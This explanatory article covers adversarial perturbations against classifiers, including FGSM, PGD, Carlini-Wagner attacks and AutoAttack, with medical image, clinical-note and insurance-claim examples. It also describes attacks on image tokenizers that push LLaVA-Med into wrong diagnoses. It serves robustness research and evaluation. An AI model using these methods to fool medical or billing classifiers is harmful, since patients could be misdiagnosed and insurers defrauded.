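# Adversarial perturbations of images, text and coded records

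## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what makes one small?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, usually with a probability for each. For example, it might classify a photograph of a mole as "benign" or "malignant", or an email as "spam" or "legitimate". Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and they have found such examples for almost every type of classifier they have examined, from logistic regression to deep neural networks. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the input values into a probability, while a deep neural network chains many such sums together with simple nonlinear steps in between.

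A figure in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, shows three pairs of medical inputs. In one pair, rotating a photograph of a benign mole changes the diagnosis from benign to malignant. In another, changing "back pain" to "lumbago" and "chronic alcohol abuse" to "chronic alcohol dependence" in a clinical note changes the patient's predicted risk of opioid abuse from high to low. The third pair is an insurance claim written in International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, which doctors use to record diagnoses and support claims for payment. Replacing the code for metabolic syndrome with codes for high blood pressure and two disorders of blood fats, while keeping the codes for heart disease and obesity, changes the decision from denial to approval.

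Another figure in the article, above these pairs, is much stronger evidence because it shows an experimental result. A neural network labels a mole benign with over 99% confidence. When a faint pattern of pixel noise, invisible to a person, is added, the same network labels the mole malignant with 100% confidence. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) ran this experiment on a classifier they had trained themselves and reported it in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. The note and the claim, by contrast, illustrate what could happen. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues state in the text that the opioid score is hypothetical, and the recoded claim is based on a medical society's billing advice, not a test of any insurer's software. For the rotation, the article cites earlier work on image classifiers in general and reports no measurement on the mole.

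### The definition

One definition covers all of these cases. Write f for the classifier, x for the original input and y for its correct label, and let S(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may produce. The attacker looks for an x′ such that

x′ ∈ S(x), f(x′) ≠ y, and y is still the correct label for x′.

The requirement that y stay correct is called label preservation. Without it the problem would be trivial, since anyone can get the answer "malignant" by submitting a photograph of a melanoma, and the answer would be right. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer t replaces f(x′) ≠ y with f(x′) = t. With only two classes, the two goals are the same.

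The problem can also be reversed, by fixing the error and looking for the smallest change that produces it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which introduced the term "adversarial examples", Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest r for which f(x + r) equals a chosen wrong label. The two versions give much the same information. If the smallest change that works has size 0.03, an attacker can succeed with a limit of 0.03 but not with a limit of 0.02.

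No formula can check whether a perturbation preserves the true label, so somebody outside the classifier has to know the right answer. This is rarely a worry for faint pixel noise, and Szegedy and colleagues simply assume that tiny changes do not normally alter the true class. Rotating the image of a mole does not change the diagnosis either. It is less clear that the changes to the clinical note preserve its label, because although lumbago is a kind of back pain, a doctor might well distinguish alcohol abuse from alcohol dependence. With the claim, it is hard even to say what y is. The codes on both lists are supposed to be true of the patient, and the correct answer is whether the insurer ought to pay, which depends on contract and policy as much as on medicine. For many moles, too, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, no single person can definitively settle whether the label should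 be benign or cancerous, and an attacker could choose exactly those.

### What counts as small

Attacks on images and attacks on billing records differ mostly in S(x). For pixel noise, S(x) is usually a "ball" around the original image, meaning every image within some distance ε of it. This distance is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For rotations, S(x) covers a range of angles, often together with a range of horizontal and vertical shifts. For text, it is the set of versions with up to a fixed number of words replaced, each by one close enough in meaning. For a list of diagnosis codes, it can be the set of lists made by adding or removing up to a fixed number of codes. A table with columns for age, dose and total cost needs a stricter S(x) that contains only feasible records, which are rows that obey the rules for their columns. For example, an age can't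 be 210, and the total cost must equal the sum of its parts.

A ball needs a distance, and three are in common use. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field, define them as follows. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the root. The ℓ0 distance is the number of values that changed at all, by however much. Take an image of only four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two ways of altering it:

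| Change to the four pixels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02, −0.02, +0.02, −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, +0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |

The two changes are equally large under ℓ2, since √(4 × 0.02²) and √(0.04²) both equal 0.04. The spread-out change, which alters four values by 0.02 each, is half the size of the other under ℓ∞ (0.02 versus 0.04) and four times its size under ℓ0 (four altered values versus one).

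The disagreement between the distances is much greater on a real image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Shifting each of them by 0.02 still gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.02, but the ℓ2 distance is about 7.8. Turning one white pixel black, which a careful viewer might spot, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. Whether a perturbation is small therefore depends on the distance used, and a classifier that withstands perturbations that are small under one distance may fail against those that are small under another. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner accordingly built a separate attack for each of the three distances, and reported that their attacks were never less effective than the earlier ones they compared them with.

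These distances need some care when applied to codes. Suppose a program stores a claim as a long row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every code that is present. The recoded claim in the *Science* figure has one code removed and three added, so its ℓ0 distance from the original is 4. Its ℓ∞ distance is 1, as it would be for any alteration. An ℓ∞ budget is therefore useless here, because it rules out every change if it is below 1 and allows every change otherwise. Pixel distances are also a poor measure of rotation, since turning a photograph by a few degrees can change many of its pixels by large amounts, although a person would hardly call the picture different.

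The early literature on evading spam filters mostly did not require perturbations to be small. Serban and colleagues note that work from that period could go as far as altering every character of an email. They argue that the size of the change makes no difference to security, because a machine cannot distinguish a heavily altered input from a lightly altered one. That seems right where no person ever looks at the input. Where someone does look, a small change is less likely to attract attention. Even where nobody looks, limiting the size of the change is a simple, though imperfect, way to ensure that the correct label stays the same.

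### What the attacker knows

An image with 150,528 values has far too many allowed variants for an attacker to try one by one, so attackers usually use the gradient to choose a change. The gradient is calculated from the error score used in training, which is low when the classifier puts a high probability on the correct label and high when it does not. It has one entry per input value, which gives how steeply the error score climbs as that value goes up. If the entry for a pixel is +3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the error by about 0.03. If the entry is −2, darkening it by 0.01 raises the error by about 0.02. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the classifier's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the error on a fixed set of examples goes down. The attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the example to push the error up.

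An attacker needs the classifier's parameters to compute its gradient directly. An attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs, or works on a substitute model and hopes that the result also works on the classifier.

Researchers studied both situations in spam filters well before anyone tried them on deep networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows everything about it. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a weight according to how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The weights of such a simple model serve the same purpose as the gradient, since they show the spammer which words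 lower the total most, and the spammer adds those first. Dalvi and colleagues called the lowest-cost version of a message that gets through its "minimum cost camouflage". Finding it is the least-change problem with cost in place of distance.

Dalvi and colleagues allowed 20 changes per message and tested the attack on an archive containing 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of these when they were unaltered, all 481 when the spammer could add words, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. A second filter, designed to anticipate this spammer, missed only 93 of the messages with added words, but it was given the spammer's strategy and the limit on changes. When the spammer and filter kept taking turns adapting to each other in the word-adding version, they never reached a stable state, because words that indicated legitimate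 mail in one round indicated spam in the next, and then switched back.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that spammers hardly ever have perfect knowledge of a filter. Their spammer can only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks. The method begins with one blocked message and one accepted message, and changes the words of the first into those of the second, one at a time, until the filter's decision changes. The spammer then has a blocked message and an accepted message that differ by a single word, and can use them to test the effect of other words. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, disguising a message took a median of 10 to 34 word changes, depending on the filter and on the word list the spammer drew from. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000. These figures leave out the runs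 in which the spammer never found a usable starting pair (16% for one filter, 28% for the other), so they somewhat overstate how well the attack works.

An attacker may not be able to send thousands of test messages unnoticed. They can instead build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its parameters, and submit the result to the real target. If the adversarial example also fools the target, it has transferred. There was no obvious reason to expect this to work on deep networks, since each training run produces different parameters.

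By 2013 Battista Biggio and others had already used gradients to attack support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues showed how tiny the changes to an image could be, and how well they transferred to other networks. In one test on handwritten digits, a network misclassified 43% of the adversarial examples made for another network, even though the two had been trained on entirely separate data. Random noise of the same size produced an error rate of 2.7%. Serban and colleagues report in their survey that adversarial examples made for neural networks can also mislead quite different types of classifier, such as kernel methods.

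Transfer is partial, though, and an attack built on a substitute model can be much weaker than one built with full access to the target. In the mole experiment, the classifier was right on 87.6% of clean images, on none under white-box attack, and on 37.9% when the noise came from a separately trained model of the same design. Finlayson and colleagues suspected in 2018 that substitutes would work well in medicine, because most published medical image classifiers start from one of a few publicly available networks.

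### Chosen changes and random ones

Comparisons with random noise suggest that classifiers are not fragile to every small change, such as a speck of dust on the lens. In one of the digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times as strong, left it at 51%. Random noise pushes some pixels in the harmful direction and others in the opposite direction, so the effects largely cancel, whereas an adversarial perturbation pushes every pixel in the harmful direction. According to the *Science* article, the noise added to the mole image looks random, but the probability of its arising by chance is close to zero.

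The effect of adding words to spam also depends on which words are added. In a companion study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek found that padding spam with random dictionary words made it look more like spam, because spammers had been doing this for some time and the filters had learned to treat it as a sign of spam. Adding thirty words chosen with the help of test queries got half of the blocked spam through.

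An adversarial perturbation is therefore the most damaging change in S(x), or the closest to it that the attacker can find. Ordinary test accuracy is an average over inputs that nobody has tampered with, so it is very weak evidence of how a model performs in this worst case.

### Measuring an attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker can perturb each one within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. In the 2004 spam experiments, the filter caught 387 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and 73 after the synonym swaps. Its robust accuracy on spam was 73 out of 481, or 15%. The attack success rate was 314 out of 387, or 81%, because the 94 messages that the filter missed before the attack do not count as successes. A classifier that was already inaccurate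 can therefore have low robust accuracy even if attacks cause few new errors.

Both numbers depend on S(x) and on how thoroughly the attack searches it. A robust accuracy of 60% means that a particular attack with a particular budget failed on 60% of the inputs. A better attack with the same budget might find errors that the first one missed, and the errors already found would still count. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, unless it comes with a mathematical proof covering every change in S(x).

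## How is pixel noise computed, and how little is enough?

An attacker who knows a classifier's parameters can compute damaging noise for an image from a single gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives the method from a linear classifier, where the arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

### The worst noise for a linear classifier

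Take a logistic regression that computes a score s from the pixel values xᵢ, with a weight wᵢ for each and a constant b, and turns it into a probability p that a mole is malignant:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a score of −2 to 12%, and a score of +1 to 73%.

If the attacker changes each pixel value xᵢ by an amount rᵢ, the score changes by w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each rᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, regardless of what happens to the other pixels. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each product then equals ε|wᵢ|, and the score rises by

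ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

For example, the 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, which here run from 0 to 1. If every weight has size 0.001, with some positive and some negative, and ε is 0.02, changing each value adds only 0.00002 to the score, but all the changes together add about 3.0. The score of a benign mole then rises from −2 to about +1, and its predicted probability of being malignant rises from 12% to 73%.

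A budget of 0.02 is more than the attacker needs here. An ε of 0.0133 is enough to bring the score up to 0, where the decision changes. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255, so one level is 1/255, or about 0.004. The attacker in this example needs 3.4 levels, which means four in a real file. (They might need slightly more, because a pixel that is already fully white can't get any brighter.)

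Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 0.02, the score typically shifts by 0.00002 × √150,528, or about 0.008. That changes the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The chosen noise is 388 times as effective, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values.

The best noise depends on the distance that defines the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker would change each value in proportion to its weight, while under an ℓ0 budget they would use the allowed changes on the values with the largest weights. With 150,528 equal weights, an ℓ0 attack is impractical because changing one value from 0 to 1 moves the score by only 0.001.

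### One step on a neural network

A deep network doesn't have one fixed weight per pixel. For very small changes, though, the gradient does the same job. In the logistic regression above, the gradient of the error score for a benign mole has the entry p × wᵢ for pixel i, which always has the same sign as the weight. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the weights with the gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

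Here L is the error score, θ stands for the classifier's parameters, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of L with respect to the pixel values. The sign function turns each positive entry into +1 and each negative entry into −1, so every pixel changes by the full amount allowed, however small its gradient. This calculation, called the fast gradient sign method, finds the worst allowed noise exactly for logistic regression and approximately for a deep network.

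The approximation was good enough to cause very high error rates. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the error rate of a logistic regression that separated threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

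A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range and is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that each pixel of a digit essentially means "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the altered digits easily. Much smaller changes are enough for larger photographs. In their best-known example, an ε of 0.007, about one brightness level on the scale the network used, changed how GoogLeNet, a network for ordinary photographs, classified an image.

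### Many small steps

The gradient gives the slope only at the original image. In a deep network the slope changes as the image changes, so a pixel that was worth brightening at first may be worth darkening a little later. Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

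xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection: if a step has gone outside the budget, the attacker moves to the nearest image inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this just means resetting any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the limit it has passed. The attacker also keeps every pixel between black and white. (The word "descent" is there because raising the error is the same as descending on its negative.)

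Suppose a pixel's original value is 0.500, with ε = 0.02 and α = 0.005. The attacker usually begins from a random point within ε of that value, say 0.512. Two upward steps take the pixel to 0.522, and the projection puts it back at the limit of 0.520. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it to 0.515. For digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with an ε of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used 7 or 20 steps of two brightness levels with an ε of eight. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, which leaves room for pixels to change direction.

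The extra steps matter most against a network that has been made harder to attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. Testing it with the one-step method alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

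PGD might still get stuck at a point where no small step helps, while another image within the budget would cause a much larger error. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of test images and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different images, but the final error scores were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Researchers found over the next few years that this conjecture depends on the network having useful gradients.

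### The smallest change that works

PGD works within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner instead took up the least-change version of the problem, looking for the smallest r that produces a chosen wrong answer t. "Smallest change such that the answer is t" is hard to search for directly, because the answer jumps from one class to another with nothing in between. They replaced it with a sum that changes smoothly:

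minimise ‖r‖ + c · g(x + r)

The first term is the size of the change. The second measures how far the classifier is from outputting t. A network computes one raw score per class before converting the scores to probabilities, and g is the highest raw score among the other classes minus the raw score of t, or zero if t is ahead. If t is "malignant" and scores 1 while "benign" scores 4, g is 3. Once "malignant" catches up, g is zero, and any further improvement comes from making the change smaller.

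The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the search leaves the image unchanged. If it is too large, the search reaches the wrong answer quickly but changes the image more than necessary. In a test on digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes grew. When comparing versions of g, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, halving the range each time, and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value.

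To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attacker searches over a new variable u and sets each pixel to (tanh(u) + 1)/2. The finished pixels must then be rounded to whole brightness levels to make a valid image. Earlier attacks could ignore the rounding, but some of Carlini and Wagner's changes are so small that rounding can undo them. When it does, they repair the image by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

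They tested the attacks on 1,000 photographs that Inception v3, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, had labelled correctly. The attacks for all three distances succeeded on every photograph, with these average sizes:

| Wrong answer the attacker wanted | Pixels changed | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 48 | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| A class chosen at random | 410 | 0.96 | 0.006 |
| The least likely class | 5,200 | 2.22 | 0.01 |

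Each photograph has 89,401 pixels, so 48 pixels are about one in 1,900. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.004 is one brightness level. Carlini and Wagner also write that changing the lowest bit of each pixel, which is also a change of one level, is enough to get any desired label. Their averages for chosen labels are about 1.5 and 2.5 levels, so one level can't be enough for every image.

The one-step method needed the same 0.004 to cause any wrong answer, but it produced a randomly chosen class only 2% of the time. The more careful search therefore helps most when the attacker wants one particular answer out of many. Its advantage is probably smaller with two classes, such as benign and malignant.

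The choice of raw scores over probabilities turned out to be important. If the raw scores for three classes are 4, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of about 94%. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves the decision unchanged but brings that probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual error score then becomes exactly zero, and an attack that follows it makes no progress. A defence called defensive distillation had this effect and cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image.

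### A fixed set of attacks for testing

Many later defences also looked strong only because their testers used a weak attack or tuned it badly. Croce and Hein (2020) responded in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

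Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The first step is 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget. At set points, the program halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the error or if the best result has stopped improving. The search then resumes from the most damaging image found so far.

One of these versions uses the ordinary error score. The other uses a ratio that doesn't depend on the scale of the raw scores:

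−(score of the correct class − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the ratio is −3/4. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −3/4, so the gradient doesn't vanish. When Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ noise, the choice of error score mattered more than the step size. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best ordinary PGD with the usual error score. Automatic step sizes lowered it to 54.0%, and also switching to the ratio lowered it to 48.5%. The ratio needs at least three classes, so it doesn't work unchanged on a two-class classifier of moles.

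The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that works. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradients are missing or misleading.

Croce and Hein applied the AutoAttack package to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed robust models. In all but two cases, it produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. Passing the test doesn't prove that a network is robust, but using it makes an inflated figure much less likely.

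### Attacks without the parameters

A black-box attacker who sees the classifier's probabilities can still estimate its gradient by shifting one value at a time and measuring how the output changes. For the 224-by-224 image, a single estimate takes over 150,000 queries, and PGD needs a new one at every step. Square Attack needs far fewer queries. It tries random changes to square regions of the image and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image.

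In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used another kind of query-based search to test whether changing a single pixel could fool a network. The ℓ0 limit is one pixel, but the ℓ∞ distance is unrestricted because the attacker may give that pixel any colour. Their method, differential evolution, starts with a pool of candidates, each consisting of a pixel position and a colour. It repeatedly combines candidates to make new ones, and a new candidate replaces an old one if it gives the correct class a lower probability.

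Su and colleagues report that changing one pixel could change a classifier's answer for 68.36% of test images in a version of CIFAR-10 from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. The figure for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, was 16.04%. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so each one matters much more.

The 68% figure needs some caution because success rates were much lower on the original CIFAR-10 images. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* reports rates for three networks of 63.5% to 71.7% on the Kaggle version and 22.6% to 35.2% on the original, where the attack worked under tighter restrictions. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also defined success more strictly than the original study, counting only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. Even the lower rates show that some networks are much more sensitive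 to some pixels than to others, whereas in the linear example no single value has much influence.

Attackers who can't send that many queries can compute the noise on a substitute model, which they can train on similar data or on the target's answers to fewer queries. How well the noise transfers depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Mądry and colleagues measured this on their hardened CIFAR-10 network, using PGD with 7 steps each time. Accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker used the network itself, 64.2% with a separately trained copy hardened in the same way, and 86.0% with a substitute that had the same design but ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%. Carlini and Wagner found that attackers can improve transfer by continuing after the substitute first makes an error, until it scores the wrong class well above the right one. The larger margin makes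 the error more likely to persist on a slightly different model.

### Three medical classifiers in 2018

Finlayson and colleagues used PGD in the 2018 mole experiment and ran the same attack on eye and chest images. They built one classifier to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye, and another to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Their third, the mole classifier, was built to detect melanoma in close-up photographs of skin.

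Each classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used network already trained to classify everyday photographs. Finlayson and colleagues trained it further on public medical images. They split the eye and chest images by patient, so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. They computed the noise by running PGD for 20 steps with an ε of 0.02. In the black-box version, they computed it on a separately trained ResNet-50 and then used it against the target classifier.

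They also tested visible patches, which have no limit on how far the pixels inside them can change. The attacker designs one patch for many images by adjusting it to raise the average log-probability of the wrong answer over all the training images, with the patch at random positions, angles and sizes. The finished patch should then work on images the attacker has never seen.

A patch could also cause errors for a dull reason: it might cover up the disease, or add something that really does look diseased. As a control, Finlayson and colleagues made "natural" patches from the images that the classifier had assigned most confidently to the wrong class, and pasted them in at the same scale. Accuracy in each condition was as follows:

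| Images given to the classifier | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Noise, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

White-box noise made every answer wrong, with an average confidence that rounded to 100%. Transferred noise left almost no answers correct on eye images, but more than a third correct on skin images. The patches transferred better than the noise on chest and skin images.

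Accuracy measures only part of the damage. The study also reports the AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For skin images with transferred noise, 37.9% of the answers were still correct, but the AUC was only 0.071, so the noise had almost reversed the ranking.

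The control also looks less harmless when measured by AUC. Natural patches reduced accuracy on chest X-rays by under three percentage points, but the AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, close to guessing. Accuracy could stay high despite this if most of the test images were healthy, since a classifier that labels nearly every image healthy would still usually be right. The adversarial patches were much more damaging by either measure, with AUCs of 0.004 or less, so covering part of the image can't explain their whole effect.

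These were demonstration models, and the skin classifier's AUC on unaltered images was 0.858, below the 0.91 to 0.94 of the published system it imitated. In the notes to *adversarial medicine*, the study's code repository, Finlayson writes that a second type of network, Inception, gave almost identical results. He also warns that he found big problems in the datasets and trusts them only for proofs of concept. The experiment shows that the attack works on networks of this type, but not how often it would succeed against a product in a clinic.

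### What an ε of 0.02 means

Finlayson and colleagues describe 0.02 as the largest change allowed to any pixel value, but they don't state the range of those values. Programs commonly rescale pixels before giving them to a network, and the same number means something quite different on each scale:

| If pixel values run from | An ε of 0.02 equals |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5.1 brightness levels |
| −1 to 1 | 2.6 brightness levels |
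| 0 to 255 | 0.02 of a brightness level |

They used the software library CleverHans, which has separate settings for ε and for the lowest and highest pixel values, so we can't infer the pixel range from the choice of library. The last row seems unlikely, because an image file can't store a fiftieth of a level and it would be surprising if noise that faint still worked on a separately trained network. The budget was therefore probably between two and a half and five levels out of 255. They judged the noise imperceptible, which is plausible at either end of that range.

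The step size is also unclear. The paper's formula has ε where Mądry and colleagues have the smaller α, which, taken literally, would mean using the whole budget in every step. This may be a slip, because CleverHans has a separate setting for the step size, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose a value.

### Newer medical models

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) used even smaller budgets on similar kinds of image. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, they used PGD to attack classifiers for chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. The budgets ranged from 0.5/255 to 8/255, and the AUC fell to 0.00 at every budget. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so a budget of 2/255 is one brightness level, 8/255 is four, and 0.5/255 is a quarter of a level. An ordinary image file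 can't store a quarter-level change, so the attacker would have to feed the pixel values directly to the classifier.

Their main target was the image tokenizer, a newer component that converts an image into a short series of codes. Some systems turn the codes back into an image and classify that. Others classify the codes directly, or pass them to a language model that answers questions about the image. Many tokenizers are public, so an attacker can study one without access to the rest of the system.

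Loughzali and colleagues compared two attacks on four tokenizers, with a budget of one brightness level. One attack used the correct diagnosis and the gradients of the whole system, including the classifier that read the rebuilt image. The other used only the tokenizer. It pushed the tokenizer's internal description of the image towards the point where the codes change, and then beyond it. Average AUCs over the three kinds of image were:

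| Tokenizer | Rebuilt image: unaltered | Whole-system attack | Tokenizer-only attack | Codes: unaltered | Whole-system attack | Tokenizer-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 |
| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 |

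The whole-system attack destroyed classification of the rebuilt images, but did much less damage when a classifier used the codes directly. The tokenizer-only attack did little harm to the rebuilt images, and its effect on the codes ranged from slight to severe. MedITok, which its developers trained on medical images, had the highest AUC on unaltered codes and by far the lowest under this attack. UniTok, which has the same design but was trained on general images, was much more robust. Loughzali and colleagues acknowledge that other differences in training could also explain the gap.

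They then ran the tokenizer-only attack on a version of LLaVA-Med that used MedITok to read images. LLaVA-Med is a vision-language model that answers written questions about medical images. The attacker needed neither the question nor the language model's parameters. With a budget of four brightness levels, only 1% of the answers in a pooled sample of 99 were still correct. One wrong answer gave a diagnosis of advanced diabetic retinopathy for a healthy retina, and another described a malignant skin lesion as benign.

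The number of altered codes is a poor guide to the damage, at least for this tokenizer. Random noise with the same maximum size as the attack changed 75% of the codes but did no harm to the answers. A weaker version of the attack changed almost all the codes and still left 98% of the answers intact. Because it stopped pushing as soon as a code had changed, it moved the internal description only about half as far as the full attack did.

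According to Loughzali and colleagues, Bhagwatkar and others had attacked general-purpose tokenizers earlier in 2026 and steered a model's image captions towards text the attacker chose. The medical results are more limited, because they come from one vision-language model and 20 images from each of three datasets, with no confidence intervals. A fall from nearly all answers correct to 1% is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but other vision-language models with different image encoders could respond quite differently.

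## Why can turning or shifting an image fool a classifier?

An attacker who adds noise to a 224-by-224 colour image can choose a separate change for each of its 150,528 values. An attacker who turns and shifts the image chooses only three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

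v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Turning an image by an angle θ moves a point r pixels from the centre by 2r × sin(θ/2) pixels. A 5° turn moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 8.7 pixels, and a 30° turn moves it by about 52.

After a turn, most pixels land between grid positions, so a program must calculate new values. For each pixel of the turned image, it finds the matching point in the original and averages the four nearest pixels, giving more weight to the closer ones. If the point lies 0.3 of the way across and 0.2 of the way down between neighboring pixels, the four weights are 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. This method, called bilinear interpolation, blurs the image slightly.

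A turn that looks slight is large by the usual distance measures. Suppose a mole has a brightness of 0.3 and the skin around it 0.8. Wherever the turn puts skin in place of mole, the value changes by 0.5, which is 25 times a noise budget of 0.02. If just 1% of the values change this much, the ℓ2 distance is about 19, compared with 7.8 for changing every value by 0.02. A guarantee that a classifier withstands noise of 0.02 therefore does not cover a turn of 5°.

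### Three ways to search for a bad angle

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) made the main measurements in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They tested a small network for MNIST digits, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The attacker could turn each image by up to 30° either way and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its width and height (three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet). Black pixels filled any space left empty.

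They compared three searches. The first was PGD, with 200 gradient steps that adjusted the angle and the two shifts instead of the pixel values. The second tried ten random settings and kept the most damaging one. The third went through a full grid of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 settings per image. Accuracy for the ordinarily trained networks was as follows:

| Turn and shift applied | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
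|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 grid settings | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Worst of the grid, turns only | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
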